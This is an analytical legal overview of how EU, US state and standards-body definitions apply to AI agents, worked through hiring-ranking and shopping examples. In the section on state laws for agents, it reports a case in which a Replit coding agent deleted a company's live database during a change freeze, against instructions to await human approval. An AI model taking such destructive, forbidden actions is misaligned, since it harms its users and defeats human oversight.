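The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*. That was six days before the high-risk duties would have started to apply. Legislators postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but left the start date for Article 50(1) unchanged. Until December 2027, the Act attaches much the same duties to a hiring assistant that rejects applicants as to a phone assistant that orders groceries.

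| Date | Duties that start to apply | Main effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; AI literacy, in a form the Omnibus later softened | All agents that are AI systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market | Companies that supply the underlying models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure under Article 50; marking of synthetic content by newly marketed systems | Agents that deal with people or generate content |
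| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking by older generative systems | Agents with image, video, audio or text generation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | Hiring assistants, and general agents if paragraph 12 survives and their vendors do not exclude high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I | Agents that act as safety components, for example in medical devices |

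## Do US state laws on automated decisions cover agents in business software?

A hiring assistant that ranks job applicants falls under automated decision laws in Colorado, California and Illinois, though some of these laws take effect only on 1 January 2027. Most of them apply based on the decision made about a person and how far a human took part in it, whereas the EU AI Act's definition depends on how software produces its outputs. The invoice agent falls outside these state laws because paying a supplier decides nothing about anyone's job, home or loan. A short script that rejects applicants who lack a licence can be covered even though it contains no AI, except in Illinois, where the law applies only to AI.

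### Colorado

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205 of May 2024, would have regulated high-risk AI systems, much as the EU Act does, but it never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), and xAI challenged it in federal court in April. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops requirements such as impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

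Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology as technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*, a tool doesn't have to decide anything itself to count. The act's duties apply when the technology materially influences a consequential decision about employment, education, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

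The basic definition does not mention AI or autonomy, so Workable's rule-based feature, which disqualifies applicants based on their answers to a form, counts as ADMT just as its agent does. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks the state to exclude "if-then" cut-offs because such tools "exercise no discretion of their own". That is true, but an applicant rejected by a badly chosen cut-off needs an explanation as much as one rejected by a model.

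An output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis" factor. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". Under the first, only a trifling or incidental factor is de minimis, while under the second, an output may be de minimis if other, independent information played a significantly larger role. Fisher Phillips warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. The department's October draft used the second reading, which is easier on employers. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November.

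The adopted rules presume material influence when a tool produces a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the recruiter's own work. Crenshaw objected that the October draft confused correlation with causation, because it applied the presumption whenever the output matched the outcome. Under that draft, a careful recruiter who independently agreed with the tool would trigger the presumption. The objection has some merit, but only the employer knows what the recruiter read, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence.

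The act leaves out several tasks that a hiring assistant performs. Routine scheduling and the communication of decisions are not consequential decisions, so the act does not cover booking an interview or sending a rejection email, though it does cover the ranking that led to the email. A tool used "solely" to summarise or organise information for human review is not ADMT either. The August notice accompanied both of its readings with a definition of an inference that included any "characterization", so a tool that calls one applicant promising in a summary is probably not being used solely to summarise.

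Another exclusion covers technology that converses with people to give them information or recommendations. It applies only if an acceptable use policy forbids using the output in consequential decisions and the technology is not marketed, configured or "intended by a person" for such decisions. The vendor's policy alone is not enough, because "a person" seems to include the customer. If a recruiter sets up a general office assistant to rank applicants, the exclusion probably no longer covers it. The exclusion also fits chatbots better than agents, since an agent that moves an applicant to another stage does more than provide information.

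Colorado divides responsibility between developers, who make or sell the technology, and deployers, who use it. In the earlier four-company example, vendor A is a developer because it sells a hiring assistant, and its customer is the deployer. Company D is probably a developer too, if it designs or markets its background-check agent for use in hiring. The makers of the language model and the calendar connector are not developers if they offer general products and don't know that A has built them into a hiring tool. But a company that designs a connector for use in a hiring tool could be a developer, even though the connector contains no model.

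The act also addresses agents added through updates. A developer must notify each deployer of an update that is likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or its stated purpose, and changes to default settings can count. Release notes are enough only if the developer tells each deployer about them directly. This duty applies only to technology the act already covers. If an update adds an assistant to an HR program that previously only stored CVs, the developer's duty to supply documentation for the assistant is more relevant.

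An employer must give notice that it uses such a tool. If the result is adverse, the employer must explain within 30 days what role the tool played. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data and to provide a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the tool's output. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first.

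### California and Illinois

California has two sets of rules from two regulators. The rules of the California Privacy Protection Agency start to apply to automated decisions on 1 January 2027. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes their definition of ADMT as technology that uses computation "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to be involved, the reviewer must:

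- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, and it defined AI much as the EU does. The agency removed references to AI after pressure from industry and Governor Gavin Newsom, according to StateScoop. It also removed "facilitate", which matters more for agents because a ranking that recruiters consult before they read every application facilitates their decision-making but doesn't replace it.

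An employer can therefore avoid these rules by having a qualified person actually review the assistant's output. But in the EU, adding an approval step does not take a hiring assistant out of the high-risk class. California's approach encourages real oversight, but coverage then depends on what recruiters do each day, which a vendor cannot know when it sells the assistant.

The privacy rules apply to decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. They cover businesses that use the technology and meet one of three thresholds in the state's privacy law, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Colorado has no such threshold. Businesses covered by the privacy rules must give notice before use, answer requests for information and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes that employers are exempt from the last duty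 when they use a tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

The other rules come from the California Civil Rights Council and took effect on 1 October 2025, according to its *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions about recruitment, hiring and promotion. They cover technology that uses AI, algorithms, statistics or other data processing, even if it only helps a person make the decision, according to Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025*. Employers must keep data from these systems for at least four years.

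Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reported that the council left the legislature to decide how far AI developers are liable. But the council's rules treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's "agent", in the older legal sense of a representative. A vendor that runs the screening itself may therefore share the employer's liability, while one that only licenses software has a better argument that it isn't liable.

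Illinois's HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. It defines AI in almost the same words as the EU Act, including the requirement that the system "infers" how to generate outputs. Adding a language model to a fixed workflow can therefore bring that workflow into scope, as it can in the EU. The law places duties on employers and covers decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal.

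Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* explains that Illinois employers may not use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect or use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Employers must also give notice that they use AI in employment decisions. According to Workplace Privacy Report, this duty applies when AI "influences or facilitates" a decision, but the statute sets no minimum degree of influence.

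In May 2026, Illinois proposed detailed rules for notices about AI in employment decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reported that the notice would have had to explain how the employer uses the technology and what kinds of data it considers. The Illinois Department of Human Rights withdrew the proposal within weeks, but Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) says the statutory duties remain in effect. Employers must therefore still give notice, but it is unclear what the notice must include.

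| | Colorado act | California privacy rules | California employment rules | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Technology | Computation on personal data | Computation on personal information | Computational processes, with or without AI | AI only |
| Required influence | More than trivial, and affects the outcome | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Makes or facilitates a decision | No minimum |
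| Decisions | Seven areas, including employment | Five areas, including employment | Employment | Employment |
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Businesses above a threshold | Employers and those acting for them | Employers |
| Spreadsheets | Excluded if they require human analysis and use no machine learning or language model | Excluded unless they replace human decisions | Excluded unless they make the decision | No express exclusion |

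### When a spreadsheet contains an agent

Suppose a recruiter tracks applicants in a spreadsheet. A formula awards points for experience and qualifications, and the recruiter sorts the rows by score and reads down the list. Then the spreadsheet program gains an agent. The recruiter asks it to read the attached CVs, fill in a column headed "fit" and sort the list by that column.

Colorado excludes a spreadsheet only if a person has to analyse it and it does not "use" machine learning or a language model. The first version probably qualifies for the exclusion because the recruiter has to interpret the scores, but the second version does not qualify. A spreadsheet that isn't excluded falls under the act only if a consequential decision depends on it to more than a trivial degree. The agent's ranking easily meets that test if the recruiter relies on it.

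The meaning of "use" is less clear when the agent does something else. Suppose the old formula still ranks the applicants and the agent only puts their dates of birth into a consistent format. On a literal reading of the act, the spreadsheet now uses a language model and loses its exclusion, so the act could cover the formula's ranking even though the ranking hasn't changed. A more sensible reading would apply the exclusion to the function that produced the ranking. But the act doesn't specify this, and a company might not know which of its old spreadsheets became regulated after an update.

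The same list exempts databases without any condition about AI. Much recruiting software is a database with other features, so a vendor might argue that its hiring assistant is part of a database and therefore exempt. This argument should fail, because it would exempt nearly every hiring tool and make the detailed condition on spreadsheets pointless. The assistant is better treated as a separate technology that uses the database.

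California's privacy rules exclude ordinary technologies such as web hosting and spreadsheets, provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking, according to National Law Review. The exclusion adds almost nothing, because a spreadsheet that doesn't replace human decisions wouldn't be automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) in the first place, and one that does loses the exclusion with or without an agent. The drafting is clumsy, but it avoids Colorado's problem with the reformatted dates.

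The employment rules leave a gap because they cover systems that make or facilitate a decision but exempt spreadsheet software that does not make one. An agent in a spreadsheet that ranks applicants for a recruiter arguably only facilitates the decision, so it would be exempt, while a dedicated hiring assistant that produced the same ranking would be covered. A regulator could respond that running inside a spreadsheet program does not make an agent "spreadsheet software", and this is the more convincing reading. Existing discrimination law would apply to the employer under either reading. The question is simpler in Illinois because the definition there depends on inference, which the agent performs and a spreadsheet formula does not.

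### Two hundred applicants and one recruiter

An employer advertises a job and receives 200 applications. The hiring assistant ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20, invites five people to interviews and rejects everyone else. The recruiter could have opened the other 180 applications but didn't. In this example, the employer is large enough for California's privacy rules to apply, and all four laws are in effect.

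| | The 180 unread applicants | The 15 whom the recruiter read and rejected | Words that decide the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado act | Covered | Covered unless the recruiter's own review mattered much more | "materially influence" |
| California privacy rules | Probably covered | Not covered if the recruiter reviewed them properly | "without human involvement" |
| California employment rules | Covered | Covered | "facilitate" |
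| Illinois act | Covered | Covered | "artificial intelligence" |

Colorado's definition includes both automated and assisted decisions, so it doesn't matter which term describes the decision on the 180 applicants. Only the ranking separated them from the 20 whose files the recruiter opened, so it was far more than a trivial factor. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), contains a closely parallel example in which an employer uses a tool to select 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and all 77 others receive notices about the adverse result.

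The presumption of material influence may fit the 180 unread applicants less well than the others. Both options in the August notice applied it to output that the decision-maker reviewed or that was "used to screen data made available to the decision-maker". The second phrase describes the unread applicants' case exactly. In the passage that Staney quotes from the adopted rule, the presumption applies when the deployer reviewed the output. If that were the only trigger, an employer could argue that no presumption applies to scores its recruiter never looked at. That would be perverse but make little practical difference, since the attorney general could prove influence from the ranking and the list of opened files.

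The employer has a better defence for the 15 applicants whose CVs the recruiter read before rejecting them. It can show that the recruiter studied the CVs, understood the job and was free to disagree with the assistant. If the CVs played a significantly larger role than the scores, the ranking may count as de minimis. The employer can't make this argument about the 180, because their applications had no review besides the assistant's ranking.

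The answer is least certain under California's privacy rules. The employer could argue that the only decision was whom to interview, and that a qualified recruiter made it after looking at the ranking. The recruiter knew what the scores meant, decided to stop at 20 and had the authority to continue. On this view, a human was involved in all 200 outcomes.

But a person must review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision. The recruiter analysed nothing about the applicant ranked 21st, whose CV was relevant to the decision. The recruiter chose to read 20 files, and the assistant determined which ones. Each rejection is probably a separate decision, since the rules protect individuals and each applicant lost a separate opportunity. On that reading, the 180 rejections had no human involvement. The rules would be clearer if they specified whether a reviewer has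 to look at each applicant.

The employer might respond by having the recruiter open all 200 files for a few seconds each. That would satisfy a requirement to look at the files, but hardly a requirement to analyse them. If the recruiter read all 200 properly, California's privacy rules would no longer cover the assistant, but the employer would lose much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

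Even if the 180 fall within those rules, they may gain less than they would in Colorado. They would be entitled to notice and to information about how the assistant produced its output, but the hiring exception could remove their right to opt out or appeal. In Colorado, each of them could ask for a human review, although an employer that received 180 requests would very likely dispute whether reviewing them all was "commercially reasonable".

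Under the two employment laws, it doesn't matter which files the recruiter opened. Under the California rules, the ranking at least facilitated every outcome, and the main question is whether it disadvantaged people because of race, disability or another protected characteristic. The same question arises under the Illinois act, which also adds a duty to give notice. Bloomberg Government describes this duty as covering job applicants as well as employees.

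If the employer replaces the assistant with a points formula that a person wrote, Illinois's HB 3773 no longer applies to any of the 200 applicants, because the formula contains no AI. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the formula can still fall under both sets of California rules and the Colorado act. However, Colorado's August notice suggested that an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that it based the decision on a documented and consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum grade average. Reading the top 20 is different, because the score needed for 20th place depends on who else applied.

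Giving the assistant more freedom would change the answers much less. If the assistant, rather than the recruiter, decided to show only 20 names, the answers under the Colorado and Illinois laws and the California employment rules would stay the same. The employer would have a weaker argument under the privacy rules, because no person would have chosen the cut-off, but those rules would apply to the assistant in the same way as to a script with the number 20 written into it.

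### Federal attempts to limit state laws

President Trump has issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal any state law, and only Congress or the courts can displace one. In June 2026, a federal bill to override state AI laws was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), which gives Colorado's old start date. Colorado still adopted its rules in November, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan expected both the Colorado act and California's privacy rules to start on 1 January.

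According to Goodwin, the federal administration's efforts to pre-empt state laws were among the concerns that led Colorado to reconsider its 2024 act. The replacement requires much less of companies.

xAI's lawsuit could still delay Colorado's new law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. However, the April order concerned the 2024 act, and xAI would need to show why its objections also apply to a law that no longer regulates AI systems as such. Employers may have some leeway at first in any case, because the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, though Crenshaw points out that this statement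 does not bind the office.

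## Which US state laws cover an agent that acts without making a regulated decision?

An agent that empties a folder, orders groceries or writes to a plumber usually makes none of the decisions listed in automated decision laws. Most other state AI laws also require little or nothing of its maker, because they ban conduct with certain intentions, govern conversations or apply only to companies that train the largest models. The more useful laws are a 1999 model act on electronic contracts and a California statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

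An agent can cause serious harm without refusing anyone a job, a loan or a home. *SB 1106* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill on agents, cites Jason Lemkin's 2025 report that an agent on Replit's programming platform had deleted his company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite instructions to wait for human approval. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

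### Texas leaves out autonomy

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text should still be current because, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026), the legislature did not meet that year. The Texas definition of an AI system follows the EU's closely, with two omissions.

| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Texas HB 149 | Effect of the difference |
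|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | "any machine-based system" | None |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | No equivalent | Almost none |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | No equivalent | None, because the EU element is optional |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | "for any explicit or implicit objective" | None |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs" | None |
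| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "including content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations" | None, because both lists are open |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | The same words | None |

The Texas definition leaves out autonomy, but this changes little because almost all software meets that part of the EU definition. The invoice agent and the workflow that uses a model to read invoices are both AI systems in Texas, as in the EU, and the rule-only workflow probably isn't. But HB 149 has no equivalent of recital 12's exclusion for rules written only by people, and it requires courts to construe the law broadly. Borderline software, such as a hand-designed credit scorecard, may therefore fall more easily within the Texas definition than the EU one.

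Texas lawmakers have not defined AI consistently. An early text of the bill defined it as machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models on data, which would have excluded an agent that follows deterministic rules. A separate law for government bodies, *S.B. No. 1964*, does mention "varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". Read strictly, this wording requires adaptiveness, so the law might not cover an agent that never changes, unless zero adaptiveness counts as a level.

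The breadth of HB 149's definition hardly matters for private companies, because the law places so few restrictions on them. They may not develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the "sole intent" of infringing someone's constitutional rights. The law also includes bans on certain illegal sexual material and rules on biometric data.

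Suppose vendor E's office agent deletes half of a shop's customer records while tidying the database. The agent is clearly an AI system under Texas law, but E has not broken HB 149, since E intended none of the harms the law lists. The owner of an invoice agent that pays a fraudster has not broken it either. Even if a hiring assistant rejects far more women than men, that alone does not establish a breach, because under HB 149 a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove intent.

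Government agencies must also tell consumers who interact with an AI system that it is AI, even if this is obvious. A Texas city must therefore disclose that an agent writing to its residents is AI, but it need not tell a resident that an agent has changed their record in the background. State agencies must include AI systems in their technology inventories too. A broad definition does have an effect here, because an agent that an update adds to an office program must be listed.

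Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149, and a company first has 60 days to correct a violation. After that, the penalty for a violation that cannot be corrected is $80,000 to $200,000. A company is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way.

Under a law based on intent, companies know what they must avoid and are not penalized for honest mistakes. But such a law suits agents badly, because the typical accident starts with a legitimate request that the agent carries out wrongly. Mississippi has gone further in separating the definition of AI from legal duties. The stated purpose of *House Bill 1723* (2026), which the Mississippi Legislature sent to the governor, is only to define the term "artificial intelligence".

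### Laws about conversation

State lawmakers have shown much more interest in chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year.

Utah's generative AI law, first passed in 2024, is mainly about disclosure. It covers systems trained on data that hold human-like conversations with people, and a business that uses one must disclose that it is AI if a consumer clearly asks. Suppose a shop in Utah has an agent that answers customers' questions and manages their orders. If a customer asks whether she is talking to a person, the shop must make sure she gets a truthful answer. If the agent cancels her order overnight without writing to her, the disclosure rule doesn't apply because there was no conversation.

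California's companion chatbot law is narrower still. State laws on AI companions generally cover systems that simulate a sustained, human-like relationship, according to Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*. According to CalMatters (2026), the California law bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. California added to its rules on these chatbots in September 2026 with SB 1119, a children's safety law.

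A system assistant that only carries out tasks is not a companion in this sense, no matter how many apps it can operate. If a companion chatbot could also shop, the law would apply to it, but the protocol would cover its conversations, not its purchases.

Two Illinois bills came closer to covering actions. HB 3021 would have banned certain deceptive dealings in which a consumer interacts with a "chatbot or AI agent", but it failed, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). SB 3368, as introduced, applied to chatbots that provide any substantive "response, information, advice, or action", according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026). However, the company behind the chatbot would have been liable only for harmful or incorrect information, so it might not have been liable if its agent described an order accurately and then placed a different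 one.

### Laws about the largest models

California's SB 53 regulates companies that develop the most powerful models. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) says that the law focuses mostly on very large models and places no obligations on deployers. New York's RAISE Act, which Steptoe listed among enacted laws in March 2026, also regulates developers of the largest models.

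In the four-company example, company B might have duties under both laws because it trains the language model. Vendor A, which builds a hiring assistant on that model, would have none, and neither would the maker of the calendar connector or the employer. Google trains the model and supplies the system assistant, but its duties would come from developing the model and would not include checking that the assistant buys the right number of light bulbs.

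California may add more rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The legislature had just approved more than 20 AI bills, but *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) describes them as restrictions on particular sectors. One of the bills' aims was to keep people legally responsible for consequential decisions, which again leaves out an agent that only deletes or buys things.

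### California's attempt to define agentic AI

One California bill, Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106, would have defined agents directly. It began in February 2026 as a bill about data brokers and became one about "agentic artificial intelligence" in June. The Senate's 39–0 vote was apparently on the data broker version, since GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) lists no amendments from before the bill reached the Assembly.

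The June definition covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose outputs depend partly on chance. The AI also had to be capable of three things at once:

- pursuing multistep or abstract objectives by dividing up or delegating tasks
- taking actions, such as running code or making purchases
- "egressing the network or shell", which roughly means reaching beyond the computing environment it runs in

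The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supported the idea but objected to the wording. It argued that some agents are not stochastic, and that an agent able to carry out tasks and use outside services would fall outside the definition if it lacked the third capability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the definition was "neither simple nor broad".

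The replacement text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1106* (2026), described an AI system that could pursue abstract or multi-step goals by "independently breaking them into tasks" or delegating them. The system also had to be able to change its behaviour in response to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and to "act in the world". The examples of such action included using external tools and making purchases. The last example, "operating outside its own", seems to be missing a noun.

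This wording separates two programs that the EU definition treats alike. The invoice agent fits the wording because it works out the steps for settling an invoice itself. The workflow that uses a model to read invoices does not, because a person has already divided the job into steps. The system assistant probably fits even if its owner has chosen "ask every time", since the test is what the system *can* do. The connector does not fit, because it contains no AI.

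SB 1106 would have added agents to the state's inventory of high-risk automated systems and to an analysis of threats to critical infrastructure, but it would have required nothing of vendors. A committee approved the new text by 12 votes to 0 on 1 July, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee then placed the bill on its suspense file, where bills wait for a decision on their cost. The committee's *Agenda* (2026) listed the bill for 13 August. The committee held the bill that day, and the legislative session has since ended.

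California enacted SB 1159, which clarifies that an AI system is not a "person" under several open-government laws, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). BillTrack50's summary of an earlier version also lists "autonomous agents" among the excluded entities. The law concerns who can take part in public proceedings and does not address what an agent does to someone's files.

### Electronic agents since 1999

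For more than 25 years, state law has defined software that acts without human review. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model text that nearly every state has adopted, some with changes. A national body of state law commissioners approved it in July 1999 (Gabriel, 2000). The Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote that SB 1106 would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI, and it may be the first to define that term.

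UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated tool used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". The definition does not mention AI or inference, so it covers both a system assistant that places an order and a fixed workflow that reorders paper when stock runs low. A connector that accepts bookings without human review probably qualifies, even though it contains no model.

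The drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stock reaches a preset level. They called an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. But they also wrote in their official comments that AI might become able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" within the act's useful life, in which case courts could interpret the definition accordingly.

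In contracts, a person who uses an electronic agent is bound by what it does, even if nobody reviewed the particular transaction. Two such programs can form a contract with no human involved at the time. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which according to the comments includes the acts of that person's electronic agent.

UETA applies only to transactions, meaning dealings between two or more people that relate to business, commercial or governmental affairs. It therefore covers an agent that buys a sofa for its user, but not one that deletes its user's photos, because the deletion involves no one else.

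### No defence of autonomy

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, covers a wider range of actions. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Unlike UETA, the statute defines AI, in terms close to the EU's, but the definition matters little because a company whose script follows rules written by its own staff could hardly claim that the script acted autonomously.

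The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or show that someone else was partly at fault. The law creates no new right to sue, so the person harmed still needs a claim under some other law, such as negligence.

If Lemkin had sued Replit under this rule, the company could not have defended itself by arguing that the agent deleted the database autonomously. It could still have argued that Lemkin was partly at fault for giving an experimental agent access to live data.

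| Law | Agent deletes files | Agent buys goods | Agent sends a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Only with a prohibited intent | Only with a prohibited intent | Only with a prohibited intent, except for disclosure by government agencies and in health care |
| Utah's generative AI law | No | No | Possibly, in a conversation with a consumer |
| California's companion chatbot law | No | No | Only if the agent is a companion |
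| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No duty on software built on the model | No duty on software built on the model | No duty on software built on the model |
| UETA | No, unless part of a transaction | Yes | If part of a transaction |
| California's AB 316 | Yes, in a lawsuit over harm | Yes, in a lawsuit over harm | Yes, in a lawsuit over harm |

### Ten light bulbs or a hundred

Suppose a phone's owner has set the system assistant to "always allow" and tells it to order 10 light bulbs at $4 each. The assistant orders 100, and the shop's website automatically accepts the order and charges the owner's card $400 instead of $40.

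Under UETA, the owner is bound by the order by default. The assistant and the shop's website are both electronic agents, so no person has to review the purchase. The order seems attributable to the owner rather than Google, because the assistant used the owner's account to buy something for the owner, and the shop had no reason to think Google was buying the light bulbs. The comments to section 9 leave some room for argument because they refer to the person "operating or programing the machine", and here the owner operates the assistant but Google programmed it. The drafters had little reason to distinguish the operator from the programmer, since their examples mostly involve a business running its own system.

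Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of an error they made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them. This would help an owner who typed 100 instead of 10 into a website with no confirmation page.

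The rule on errors "made by the individual" is much less likely to help the owner when the assistant made the mistake. The owner asked for 10 and the assistant ordered a different number, so the individual did not make the error in the ordinary sense. The owner could reasonably argue that if the assistant's acts count as the owner's in forming the contract, its errors should too. But that argument fails if the website displayed the quantity and asked for confirmation, because the shop then offered a chance to correct the order and the assistant clicked past it.

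Another part of section 10 covers a "change" to an order. The drafters' example closely resembles this case: a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000. If the assistant's mistake is this kind of change, the owner can cancel when both sides had agreed on a security check that would have caught it, and the owner followed the check but the shop did not, though few people have such an agreement with a shop that sells light bulbs.

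That leaves the ordinary law of mistake and the terms of the contract. Much would depend on whether the shop had reason to know something was wrong. An order for 100 bulbs from someone who normally buys two might be suspicious, but a shop that also supplies builders may see such orders every day. The shop's returns policy will probably settle the matter faster than these rules.

If the shop refuses to take the bulbs back, the owner might sue Google for the extra $360. In California, AB 316 would prevent Google from arguing that Gemini chose the number by itself. Google could still point to its warning that users are responsible for purchases, or to the owner's decision to allow orders without confirmation. It might also show that the shop's page was confusing, for example if the page sold bulbs in packs of ten and Gemini ordered ten packs.

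AB 316 can also work against the owner. If the owner refuses to pay and the shop sues, the owner is a defendant who "used" AI. A claim for the price of goods may not be the kind of harm the legislature had in mind, but if the statute applies, the owner cannot argue that the assistant acted alone.

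## How do standards bodies define AI systems, agents and the people responsible for them?

International standards bodies have defined "AI agent", a term the EU AI Act does not define. But the formal definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, and the more useful descriptions come from non-binding papers. Standards bodies still influence the law. Legislators in the EU and several US states based their definitions of an AI system largely on the OECD's, and European standards now being prepared could determine much of what vendors of high-risk agents must do.

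### Where the legal definition came from

In November 2023, OECD member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system. Its first sentence requires a machine that infers from its input how to produce outputs, which must be able to influence its surroundings. The machine's objectives can be explicit or implicit. A second sentence adds that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. In an explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) wrote that the definition is meant to establish what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its Recommendation on AI. The Recommendation is not binding, so the definition did not need to be precise enough to support a fine.

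EU legislators kept nearly all of the first sentence of the OECD definition and moved autonomy and adaptiveness into it from the second. The OECD describes autonomy as a way in which AI systems differ from one another, but in Article 3(1) it reads like a condition that software must meet. That condition excludes almost nothing, probably partly because the OECD's second sentence wasn't meant to exclude anything. Texas and Illinois kept the first sentence and left out the second, and Illinois added a mention of generative AI.

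Two older definitions do not mention inference. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published by the US standards agency NIST in 2023, defines AI systems as engineered or machine-based systems that can generate outputs for given objectives and so influence real or virtual environments.

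The rule-only invoice workflow, which pays bills of €5,000 or less and refers larger ones to a manager, gives different results under these definitions.

| Definition | Objectives | Must the system infer? | Is the rule-only workflow an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Defined by people | No | Yes, on a literal reading |
| NIST framework | Any given set | No | Yes, on a literal reading |
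| OECD, as revised in 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "infers" |
| EU AI Act | Explicit or implicit | Yes | No |
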